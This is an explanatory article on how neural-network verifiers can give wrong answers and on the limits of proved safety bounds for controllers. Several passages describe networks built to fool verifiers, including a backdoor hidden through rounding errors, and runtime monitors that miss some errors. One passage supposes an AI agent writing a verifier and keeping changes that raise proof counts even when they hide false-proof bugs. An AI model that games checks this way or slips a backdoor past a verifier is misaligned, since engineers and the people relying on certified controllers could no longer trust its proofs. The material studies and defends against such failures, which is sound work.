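Every proof so far relies on a solver returning "unsatisfiable". Rounding errors or a bug in the solver can make that result wrong. Rounding can also make the deployed code behave differently from the formula the solver checked.

### Three kinds of arithmetic

General SMT solvers use fractions whose numerators and denominators can grow as long as necessary, so they never round. Fast network verifiers use fixed-length floating-point numbers and round after almost every operation. α,β-CROWN, for example, runs in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. The deployed controller usually rounds too, but it may use a different precision, and its processor may add the terms of a sum in a different order.

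The order of operations matters because each result is rounded before the next operation uses it. The clamp computes ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x − 1) − 1. At x = 16,777,218, its 32-bit code outputs 3 instead of 1. If the compiler reorders the code to subtract the final 1 before ReLU(x − 1), the output is 4. That distance from the lane is unrealistic, but smaller errors appear at ordinary distances. At x ≈ 3.0000007, the code can output about 1.0000002, slightly above the proved limit of 1.

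### An invariant without a margin

The interval [−2, 2] is an inductive invariant of the clamped loop, but it has no margin, since 1.2 · 2 − 0.5 + 0.1 is exactly 2.

A computer that stores numbers in binary cannot store 1.2 or 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write 1/3 as a finite decimal. The nearest 32-bit numbers are about 1.2000000477 and 0.1000000015. Whether the bound holds now depends on how the constants are stored and who does the sum:

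| Constants | Calculation | Next deviation from x = 2 | Within the bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decimals, as written | Exact | 2 | Yes |
| Rounded to 32 bits | Exact | About 2.0000001 | No |
| Rounded to 32 bits | 32-bit floating point | 2 | Yes |
| Rounded to 64 bits | Exact | 2 − 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ | Yes |

With 64-bit constants, the bound holds because 1.2 happens to round down at that precision. With 32-bit constants and 32-bit arithmetic, the last addition rounds 2.0000001 to 2.

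None of these calculations contains a bug. An SMT solver returns a proof when an engineer types in the plant equation, but it can return a counterexample when the engineer loads the same equation from a network file, which usually stores numbers in 32 bits.

### Proving more than necessary

A margin removes the rounding problem. From anywhere in [−1.9, 1.9], the next deviation is at most 1.2 · 1.9 − 0.5 + 0.1 = 1.88, which is 0.02 below the interval's upper limit. Rounding both constants to 32 bits changes this result by less than 10⁻⁷, so the interval is invariant in all four rows of the table. A vehicle that starts within 1.9 of the lane centre therefore stays within the bound of 2.

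For a network, the engineer first has to calculate how large the rounding error can get. A single 32-bit operation changes its result by at most a fraction 2⁻²⁴, or about 6 × 10⁻⁸, barring overflow and extremely small numbers. If a node adds n products and a constant, its error is at most about

(n + 1) · 2⁻²⁴ · S

where S is the sum of the absolute values of all the terms. This limit holds for every order of addition. With 50 inputs, it is about three millionths of S. A ReLU never enlarges an error and the next layer multiplies it by known weights, so interval arithmetic can carry the limit through to the output. The engineer then proves a bound that is stricter by at least that amount.

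The formula also shows when the result could be inaccurate because large numbers cancel. For the clamp at x = 16,777,218, S is about 34 million, and rounding a number that size once can change the result by 2.

A controller that is supposed to reach its limit, as the clamp does, cannot have a margin. Its deployed code can instead end with two comparisons that replace any command above 1 with 1 and any command below −1 with −1. Comparisons do not round, so the command stays within its bound regardless of earlier errors.

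### The cost of exactness

Exact fractions get longer as a solver pivots. Every coefficient in a simplex tableau is a ratio of two determinants of the original coefficients. For 300 equations with 24-bit integer coefficients, such a determinant can have about 8,400 binary digits, over a hundred times as many as a 64-bit number. Most formulas have many zero coefficients, which keeps the determinants far below this limit, but the weights of a fully connected network are nearly all nonzero.

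Katz and colleagues say floating-point arithmetic was one of the details crucial to Reluplex's performance, and they added several safeguards against rounding errors. The solver avoided pivots that divide by very small numbers, because these magnify errors. After a certain number of pivots, it put the current values back into the original equations and added up the discrepancies. If the total exceeded a threshold, it rebuilt the tableau from the original equations with a short series of pivots, which accumulates less error than the long series it replaced. But rebuilding also introduces rounding errors, and a small discrepancy does not prove that a contradiction found by the solver is real, so the safeguards do not guarantee soundness, as Katz and colleagues acknowledge.

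A hybrid method can have most of the speed without this weakness. A floating-point simplex solver runs first and returns only which variables were basic when it stopped. An exact solver then builds the tableau for those basic variables in fractions. If one of its rows is a contradiction, the answer is "unsatisfiable"; otherwise the exact solver continues pivoting from there. A poor choice of basic variables slows the solver down but cannot produce a wrong answer. David Monniaux proposed a method of this kind for SMT solvers in 2009, mainly for problems with dense equations and large coefficients, which are slow to solve exactly.

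Verifiers based on bound propagation can also round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that the calculated range always contains the exact one. PyRAT's developers claim this kind of floating-point soundness for calculations on ordinary processors. The rounding makes the ranges slightly wider, and the results still apply to the network in exact arithmetic, not to the deployed code.

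### Networks that verifiers wrongly approved

Kai Jia and Martin Rinard (2021) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that rounding can lead verifiers to certify properties that the running network violates. They adjusted the inputs to trained image classifiers until a complete verifier could only just certify that small changes would not alter the classification. They then searched among the permitted changes and found images that the running network misclassified. The certified properties had almost no margin, like the invariant [−2, 2]. Jia and Rinard also constructed networks that caused an incomplete verifier to give false proofs.

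Dániel Zombori and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, designed networks that exploit rounding errors in the verifier's arithmetic. In 64-bit floating point, (10¹⁷ + 1) − 10¹⁷ is 0, because rounding the sum removes the 1. A network with weights this large can behave differently from what the verifier calculates. The researchers used this to add a backdoor to a network, so that a particular input pattern changed its behaviour without the verifier detecting it. Tiny random changes to the weights could expose this backdoor, but they do not defend against numerical attacks in general.

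More careful rounding in the verifier would not be enough. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Attila Szász and colleagues (2025) point out that a verifier can correctly bound a network's exact output and still miss the output that the deployed code computes. They built networks whose behaviour depends on the precision and order of operations, and these attacks succeeded against every verifier they tested. The clamp shows how the order can matter. At x = 16,777,218, it gives 3 or 4 depending on the order of two subtractions, and further layers could turn that difference into two entirely different commands.

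Two of these studies relied on networks designed to fail. An engineer who trains a controller without such tricks and proves a reasonable margin faces a much smaller risk. The risk is greater if the network comes from an outside supplier, who could have built in the weakness. The error formula above helps here too, because weights like 10¹⁷ make the error limit too large to leave a useful bound.

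### Planting counterexamples

Bugs are harder to anticipate than rounding. To find them, a tester needs properties that are known to be false but hard for a verifier to refute. If a violation is easy to find, the verifier finds it in a quick preliminary search and never runs the code that produces proofs.

In *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained networks to contain such violations. They chose a random point near each of ten inputs per network, then trained the network to misclassify that point by a small margin while classifying everything else near the ten inputs correctly. These aims conflict, and training did not settle at first because each correction undid earlier ones. It worked once they trained on the attacks from the last 300 rounds together. They then searched for each planted violation with strong attacks, including one with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps,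 and kept only those the attacks missed, which left 206 hidden violations in 26 networks. In the two networks they examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 from correctly classified inputs.

Three of the four verifiers that they tested gave false proofs:

| Verifier | Type of network | False proofs |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | Convolutional, with average pooling | 10 |
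| NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | The same | 10 |
| Marabou, 2023 version | Convolutional with tanh, and vision transformers | 29 |
| Marabou, 2024 version | – | 0 |
| PyRAT | – | 0 |

The 2024 version of Marabou and PyRAT did not support the vision transformers, so fewer tests covered them. On fully connected ReLU networks, the most common type in controllers, no verifier gave a false proof.

None of the explained errors came from rounding. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT both calculate bounds with a library called auto_LiRPA. Average pooling replaces small blocks of an image with their averages, and the library handled it correctly only when neighbouring blocks didn't overlap or leave gaps. Otherwise, it calculated bounds for the wrong network without a warning. The library's developers used the test cases to fix the bug. Marabou's developers suspect that its errors come from its interaction with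 the optimiser Gurobi, but Zhou and colleagues report that the exact cause is unknown.

α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT agreed on false proofs because both used the same faulty code from a shared library. Running two verifiers and trusting the answer if they agree therefore provides independent evidence only to the extent that the verifiers share no code.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

The network verification competition has adopted benchmarks of this type. According to Kaulen and colleagues, every property in the competition's 2025 version of SoundnessBench was false, so any reported proof revealed a bug in the tool. But a developer who knows this can tune a tool never to report a proof. The 2026 version also includes true properties. Five tools each proved 14 of its 60 properties. α,β-CROWN, whose team designed the benchmark, found 45 violations and received one penalty. Vibecheck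 found 39 and received none. CORA gave no answer on the other 46 properties, so it found no violations and received no penalty.

Across the regular track, Ladner and colleagues count 955 incorrect results for a new tool called Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The other five tools had none. These totals include missing and invalid counterexamples. Those are much less dangerous than false proofs, because an engineer who replays the counterexample discovers the mistake. Agate's developers attribute invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them for output.

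A low penalty count is weak evidence that a tool's proofs are correct. SobolBox, which only samples and optimises, received credit for 204 proofs and just two penalties, probably because most of the properties it declared true were true.

Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample if it met the constraints within a small tolerance. This enlarges the set of permitted inputs, so a property that holds for the original set can fail for the larger one. In the clamped loop, a tolerance of 0.0001 would admit x = 2.00005, from which the next deviation can be 2.00006. One tool could then prove the bound of 2 while another reported a counterexample, and both would count as correct.

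Since 2026, the input must satisfy its constraints exactly. The organisers run it through the network with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime, a program that executes network files, and ignore any output that the tool reported. There are then three possible results:

- The output breaks the property exactly. The counterexample is correct, and any tool that claimed a proof receives a penalty.
- The output breaks the property only if the organisers allow an error of up to 0.0001. The tool gets full points, but the result does not refute anyone else's proof.
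- The output does not break the property even with that allowance. The counterexample is incorrect.

Suppose a network file contained the closed loop with 32-bit constants, and a tool submitted x = 2 with the largest disturbance as a counterexample. In exact arithmetic the next deviation would be about 2.0000001, but the reference run would return 2, so the counterexample would fall into the middle group. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference run also rounds, so a fixed version makes borderline results repeatable but does not make them correct.

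### Proofs that a small program can check

Tests can only reveal bugs that the test cases trigger. A verifier can instead produce a proof for each "unsatisfiable" answer, and a much simpler program can check that proof, so people have to trust the checker rather than the verifier.

*Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) describes how proof checking works in Marabou. The proof is a tree that copies the verifier's case splits. At each split, the checker confirms that one branch assumes a ReLU is active and the other assumes it is inactive, so no case is missing. Each branch ends with a list of multipliers, which exists by Farkas' lemma. The checker multiplies the equations by these numbers, adds them up and calculates the largest value the sum can have within the variables' bounds. The equations require the sum to be zero, so a negative maximum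 is a contradiction.

Two steps of the clamped loop give a small example. Assume that the command is 1 both times, and ask whether a deviation of at most 1.9 can exceed 1.9 after two steps. The equations are:

1.2x₀ − 0.5u₀ + w₀ − x₁ = 0

1.2x₁ − 0.5u₁ + w₁ − x₂ = 0

The bounds are x₀ ≤ 1.9, u₀ = u₁ = 1, w₀ ≤ 0.1, w₁ ≤ 0.1, x₁ ≥ 1 and x₂ ≥ 1.9. With the multipliers 1.2 and 1, x₁ cancels and the sum is:

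1.44x₀ − 0.6u₀ + 1.2w₀ − 0.5u₁ + w₁ − x₂

Its largest possible value is 2.736 − 0.6 + 0.12 − 0.5 + 0.1 − 1.9 = −0.044, so this case has no solution.

Suppose the verifier made an error and returned 1.21 instead of 1.2. The term −0.01x₁ remains in the sum, and the maximum becomes −0.0352. This is still negative, so the proof is valid. The verifier can therefore calculate its multipliers in fast floating-point arithmetic, as long as the checker does its short calculation exactly. An inaccurate multiplier can make a proof fail, but it cannot make the checker accept a false bound. For example, with a limit of 2 instead of 1.9, the exact multipliers give a maximum of 0, which is a contradiction only because the violation must be strictly above 2. The inaccurate multipliers give 0.01, so the checker rejects the proof even though the bound is true.

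Real proofs also contain lemmas, because a verifier tightens many bounds as it runs. If a = ReLU(z) and the verifier has shown that a is at most 5, then z is at most 5. This step uses the ReLU, so multipliers for the linear equations alone cannot justify it. Each lemma has its own multipliers and a separate rule for the ReLU step.

### Proof sizes and coverage

Marabou originally stored every lemma it derived right away, even those the proof didn't need. An average ACAS Xu proof contained about 302,000 lists of multipliers. Isac and colleagues shrink the proofs in two ways. They start from the contradiction at the end of each branch, trace which lemmas it depends on, and delete the rest. Then they look among the remaining lemmas for ones they can remove without losing the contradiction. In the example, suppose a lemma had tightened the limit on x₀ from 1.92 to 1.9. Removing it would raise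 the maximum by 1.44 · 0.02, or about 0.029, from −0.044 to about −0.015. The maximum would still be negative, so the proof would work without the lemma.

These are averages for the simpler of their two procedures that do both:

| Networks | Lists per proof, before and after | Checking time, before and after | Change in verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 302,000 → 52,900 | 66 s → 7.8 s | +11% |
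| Safety certificates for control systems | 163,600 → 51,300 | 13.8 s → 2.6 s | +7% |
| Digit classifier, 1,750 ReLUs | 49,200 → 8,800 | 1,633 s → 266 s | +24% |
| Wine classifier | 55,300 → 34,900 | 2.7 s → 1.9 s | −2% |
| Robot navigation, 32 ReLUs | 25,500 → 8,000 | 0.32 s → 0.11 s | +5% |
| Sentence classifiers | 55,100 → 10,100 | 5.9 s → 1.0 s | +2% |

The change in verification time is relative to a version of Marabou that already records proofs, so it does not include all the time needed to produce them. Without minimisation, checking the digit classifier's proofs took longer than finding them.

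With 16 gigabytes of memory and five hours per query, the original version finished 123 of 180 ACAS Xu queries and ran out of memory on the other 57. A version that deleted unused lemmas finished 151 and timed out on the other 29. Two procedures that searched for further lemmas to remove produced smaller proofs but took more time and memory, and they finished 148 and 140 queries. The best verifiers in the 2026 competition were far faster on these networks, but the rules did not require proofs.

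On one ACAS Xu query, Marabou either ran out of memory or produced a proof that failed the check. Isac and colleagues suspect numerical instability. Marabou's answer may have been right, but without the check, an engineer would have had no reason to doubt it.

The method handles ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations, but Isac and colleagues found that it scaled reasonably to only four of the competition's benchmarks. It does not yet cover the linear bounds that the fastest verifiers depend on. Proofs for these bounds are possible in principle, because any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line for a ReLU. A verifier could output its slopes and multipliers for each branch, and a checker could recalculate the bounds exactly. The checker would also have to confirm the range of every hidden node that the lines rely on, which makes the proof longer. Ladner and colleagues cite recent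 research on proofs for network verifiers, including work by NeuralSAT's developers, and name mandatory proofs as a long-term goal for the competition.

The checker needs scrutiny too. The times in the table are for Marabou's own checker, an ordinary C++ program. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra* (Desmartin et al., 2025) presents another checker, written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and proves that it is correct. This checker did not yet handle the lemmas that tighten bounds, so it could not fully check most of the proofs in the table.

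### Verifiers written by AI

Checkable proofs become more valuable when an AI system writes the verifier, as a programming agent largely did for Vibecheck in two months. Code written that quickly can grow faster than anyone can review it. If the agent keeps changes that raise the number of proofs, it will also keep a bug that produces false proofs, unless a test exposes it.

If every answer comes with a proof, it doesn't matter who wrote the verifier or how often they rewrite it. An agent could experiment freely with the search, because a mistake there would lead to a rejected proof. But the agent should not change the checker, which has to stay small enough for people to review or for a theorem prover to verify.

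The tool ACT can catch some bugs without proofs. It runs sample inputs through the network and checks that every value lies within the range the verifier calculated for it. A value outside its range reveals a bug. This check takes little compute and works for any type of layer, but because it only tests samples, it can miss a bug that affects few inputs.

### From the network file to the formula

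A proof shows that a list of equations, bounds and ReLU pairs has no solution, but not that the list describes the network in the file. If the verifier translates a layer into the wrong equations, the checker will still accept the proof as long as every later step is correct. The pooling bug in auto_LiRPA was a mistake of this type. If a proof-producing verifier had used the same wrong assumption in its equations, its false proofs would have passed the check. SoundnessBench found the bug because it tests the whole process, from the file to the answer.

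The property must also be translated correctly. The first version of the competition's specification format had no precise grammar, so each team wrote its own parser, and these parsers differed slightly in what they accepted. Agate's, for example, did not support strict inequalities, but the answer for the invariant [−2, 2] depends on the difference between x′ > 2 and x′ ≥ 2. Version 2.0 of the format has a formal grammar and shared parsers in several programming languages.

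Isac and colleagues also note that verifiers analyze an ideal mathematical version of the network. A checked proof therefore does not account for rounding in the deployed code, and the engineer still needs a margin that covers it.

An engineer can test for both kinds of mismatch by removing the negated bound from the formula and fixing the inputs to specific numbers. The solver must then return the network's outputs for those inputs. If these outputs differ from the deployed code's by more than the calculated rounding limit, either the translation or the code is wrong.

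## What a proved bound does not cover

A controller can be unsafe even when the solver's answer is right and the deployed code matches the formula. The property must also express what safety requires, and the plant model must cover the real plant. No solver can check either premise, because each concerns how a formula relates to something outside it.

### A property that holds and permits harm

A car may be required to stay at least two metres from the one ahead. A controller that brakes at full force whenever its radar reports an object can meet this requirement, and a solver can prove that it does. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second, with another car 20 metres behind it at the same speed, and the radar mistakes a bridge for an obstacle. If both cars brake equally hard but the second driver takes a second to react, the second car needs 30 metres more road than the first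 and has only 20. It hits the first car even though the proved bound, which covers only the distance to the car ahead, holds throughout.

If an engineer adds a bound on the gap behind, there may be no command that satisfies both bounds when an obstacle is ahead and a car is close behind. Every controller then fails. The solver can detect the conflict, but a person has to decide which bound to relax, just as people had to judge whether the violated ACAS Xu property mattered.

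Solvers can help find missing properties. The engineer leaves the controller out of the formula, keeps the plant and all the properties, and asks the solver for a trajectory that satisfies the properties but still contains a particular harm, such as hard braking on an empty road. If the solver finds one, the properties do not rule out that harm. This only works for harms that somebody has thought to write down.

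### A disturbance outside the modelled range

The proof for the clamp assumes that the disturbance w never exceeds 0.1. Suppose a gust pushes a vehicle at x = 2 by 0.3 for one step, and its deviation becomes 2.2. If the air is then still, the controller brings the vehicle back within the bound in three steps. If the disturbance instead falls only to 0.1, which is within the assumed limit, the deviation passes 2.5 within six steps, and the controller can then no longer bring the vehicle back, even in still air.

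The model can also be wrong about things other than wind. On ice, steering might be only 60% as effective, which changes the term 0.5u to 0.3u. The model has no variable for grip, but the error is equivalent to an extra disturbance of 0.2u, which is never larger than 0.2. A limit of 0.3 on w would therefore have covered both the ice and the original disturbance.

### Pedestrians and pixels

The condition "the intruder is within 1,500 feet" is easy to write as a constraint because distance is one of the network's inputs, but nobody has a formula for "the camera image shows a pedestrian". A one-megapixel colour image is a list of three million numbers, and a pedestrian can appear in any part of it, in any pose, clothing and light. If there were a formula that identified the images containing pedestrians, the car could use it directly and would not need a trained network to recognise them.

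Researchers therefore verify related properties that can be defined. They can prove that no small change to the pixels of a human-labelled image alters the network's answer, but this covers only images very close to that one. They can also use a second network to generate the images, as in the taxiing benchmark, but that network may represent real images badly. Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has fundamental as well as practical limits.

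Verification therefore suits controllers with a few inputs that have a physical meaning, such as a distance, a speed or a drug concentration. If a system uses a camera, the engineer can still verify its controller separately. For example, when a perception network estimates a pedestrian's position, the engineer can verify the controller on the assumption that the estimate is wrong by at most half a metre. That assumption is again a claim about images, so the engineer has to support it with tests.

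### Margins, monitors and fallback controllers

Engineers can reduce the risk from a wrong plant model by proving the bound for larger disturbances than they expect. If the disturbance can reach d, the widest interval that the clamp keeps invariant extends 2.5 − 5d to either side of the centre. That is 2 for d = 0.1, 1.5 for d = 0.2 and 1 for d = 0.3. Above 0.3, no interval is invariant. A vehicle that starts within 1 of the centre stays within the bound of 2 even if the disturbance reaches 0.3, three times the expected 0.1. If engineers state the largest tolerated disturbance along with the bound, readers can see this margin.

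A runtime monitor checks the model's assumptions during operation. After each step of the lane-keeping loop, the software knows x, u and x′, so it can calculate the disturbance:

w = x′ − 1.2x + 0.5u

If the result is above 0.1 or below -0.1, the proof no longer applies. The alarm comes one step late, so the vehicle needs some margin. From a deviation of 1, a single push of up to 1.3 still leaves the deviation within 2, and the clamp can keep it there if the disturbance then returns to its normal range.

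A monitor can miss errors that look like ordinary disturbances. Suppose the sensor always reads 0.5 too low and there is no real disturbance. The vehicle settles 0.83 from the centre, and the monitor calculates a disturbance of exactly 0.1, which is within the limit.

Fallback controllers are for systems whose main controller nobody can verify. Suppose a large network steers the vehicle and its commands always lie between −1 and 1. If the deviation is at most 1.16, the next deviation will be below 2 even with the worst command and disturbance. Above 1.16, a switch hands control to the clamp, which keeps the deviation within 2. The solver only has to analyse the switch and the clamp, so the network can be any size. Engineers call this arrangement the Simplex architecture, which is unrelated to the simplex method.

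*Safeguarded AI* (Ammann, 2026) describes systems that combine a main controller, a runtime monitor and a backup controller, with a certificate for their combined behaviour. Such a system still needs a correct measurement of the state and a safe action to fall back on. A car can usually brake to a standstill, but an aircraft in flight needs another fallback because it cannot stop.

### The dispute over provably safe AI

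Some researchers want to extend this approach from controllers to AI in general. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that it is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Their central point is that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement or do what is provably impossible. People would not need to understand an AGI, because they could require it to prove that each action it recommends is safe, and check the proof.

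*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides the task among a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which correspond to the plant model, the property and the solver. It compares advanced AI with critical infrastructure, which already has to meet high safety standards. It proposes that, above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should be responsible for demonstrating safety.

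The most disputed premise is that people can model the relevant part of the world. Tegmark and Omohundro hold that physical, digital and social systems can be modelled precisely. Andrew Dickson objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that physics, chemistry and biology don't have anything close to complete symbolic rules. One reply is that a model can be incomplete if an interval for the disturbance covers the effects nobody has described. This works for lane keeping, where the interval can be narrow. If an AI system's actions affect what people do, an interval wide enough to cover their responses with certainty may allow almost every outcome, including harmful ones. The claim about social systems also goes far beyond current results, since the plants in the 2026 closed-loop competition had at most twelve state variables.

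*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes an older form of the objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a proof could lose its relevance when physicists revise their theories. This is a minor worry for controllers, because ice and worn brakes will invalidate a plant model long before new physics does.

Dickson also doubts that any software could obtain accurate enough data about initial conditions. Closed-loop verifiers partly avoid this problem by starting from a set of states instead of a single one. A hospital can confirm that a patient's weight and drug concentration lie within the verified ranges. But for an AI system that plans a company's research or advises a government, the starting state would include facts that nobody measures, such as other people's intentions.

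The third premise is that someone can find the proofs. Dickson points out that engineers have known the practical limits of formal verification for decades. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to remove many of these limits through automated theorem proving and mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks compute their answers. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark gives a small example in which a program analysed a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote Python code for the algorithm it found. His group then used the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

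This is the proponents' strongest reply, because software has quickly become better at finding proofs. Verifiers now take seconds to prove an ACAS Xu property that took Reluplex days. But a better search does not improve the property or the plant model. Ammann, who supports the approach, accepts this. As proofs become easier to produce, she expects trust to depend more on specifications and assumptions, and she wants people to have better tools for auditing them.

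Tegmark also proposes a law against AGI that lacks quantitative safety bounds, and compares it with the rules for selling drugs. Regulators base drug approvals on clinical trials, so the comparison supports a demand for numbers more than a demand for proofs. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) likes formal verification and wants it in a portfolio of methods, but thinks many papers about it substantially over-claim.

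### A programme changes course

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has backed the Safeguarded AI programme with £59 million. David Dalrymple, the first author of the 2024 paper, started the programme. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI can work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees, and so to build support for releasing powerful AI only through verified "gatekeepers".

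In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so quickly that he no longer saw much value in funding a team to develop specialised ones for the programme. ARIA moved the £18 million for that work towards verification tools. It later dropped a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications, which include controllers and their plants, and made cybersecurity the main focus. Existing projects continue to their planned end. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, Ammann is now director and Dalrymple is an adviser.

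Among ARIA's reasons for the change, Ammann writes that international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, and Dalrymple writes that information technology offers faster feedback. None of ARIA's reasons is a failed proof. But the change leaves fewer demonstrations on physical systems to settle the dispute about models. The gap between model and system is smaller for software, because the program text is itself a precise description of what the program does. Ammann cites verified components, including the operating-system kernel seL4, that withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a manned helicopter. She still lists controllers for energy, transport and medical devices as later targets. The programme runs until the end of 2027.

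### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation grades software by the consequences of a failure, from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. A 2011 supplement to DO-178C, the main standard, lets developers of conventional software replace some tests with formal proofs.

Learned components fit this system badly. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer give an example in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Developers of conventional software measure how much of the code their tests exercise. In a neural network, every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100% coverage and reveal almost nothing.

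In a joint project, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace applied formal methods to a network that estimates the remaining life of mechanical bearings. They found that formal methods can help assess a network's stability, robustness and intended behaviour, which are among EASA's certification objectives. Maintenance staff use the estimates on the ground, so the network does not control an aircraft.

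EASA is still preparing its AI rules. In November 2025 it published a proposal for detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. In June 2026 it released a draft of its technical guidance, extended to cover reinforcement learning and advanced automation, where the human user may be absent (EASA, 2026). Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency is now moving towards requirements for specific domains.

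In a September 2026 paper for other aviation authorities, EASA (2026) sets out the evidence it expects from applicants. They must declare the system's permitted operating conditions and show that their validation covers normal, abnormal and extreme cases. They must also justify their choice of training data, define a realistic role for the human operator, and detect declining performance after deployment. The paper does not mention formal proof, but several of its requirements concern premises that a solver cannot check. For instance, the declared operating conditions should match the ranges in the formula, and monitoring can reveal when the real plant operates outside them.

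EASA's paper also suggests that an AI-based tool may not need its own approval if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. This is an argument for checkable proofs. A verifier written by an AI system is a different kind of tool, but an infeasibility proof lets somebody check its result independently in the same way.

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is proceeding case by case. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a strategy, not a set of certification rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA favours existing methods where they suffice, and is starting with low-risk functions and networks that no longer learn once deployed. The FAA has also described characteristics for which applicants should define requirements, including the expected error, the statistical confidence in the output, and the output's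 sensitivity to small input changes. A solver can bound sensitivity over a whole range of inputs, but expected error and confidence are statistical, so estimating them requires data.

The standards bodies SAE International (American) and EUROCAE (European) are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aviation, ARP6983 / ED-324. Its first version will cover only levels C and D, because the committee has not agreed on guidance for A and B. EASA also plans to exclude learned components at levels A and B at first. The FAA's main concern is that the draft focuses on the development process instead of the finished network. Formal verification would address that concern, because a solver analyses the trained network itself.

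In August 2025, slides on SAE International and EUROCAE's standard *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now lists the document as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, a common way to train neural controllers, is due in mid-2027.

The best-documented step towards a certified product is a small network from Collins that recommends cruising altitudes. The FAA and Collins have agreed on how to show that it meets the rules. Collins's submission described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, mention no formal proof. The function is at level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice.

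Bezzecchi and colleagues expected EASA to issue its first formal approvals of learned components by the end of 2025, but EASA's paper of September 2026 names no approved product. Neither source describes a certified aircraft system whose approval depends on a solver's proof about a neural network.
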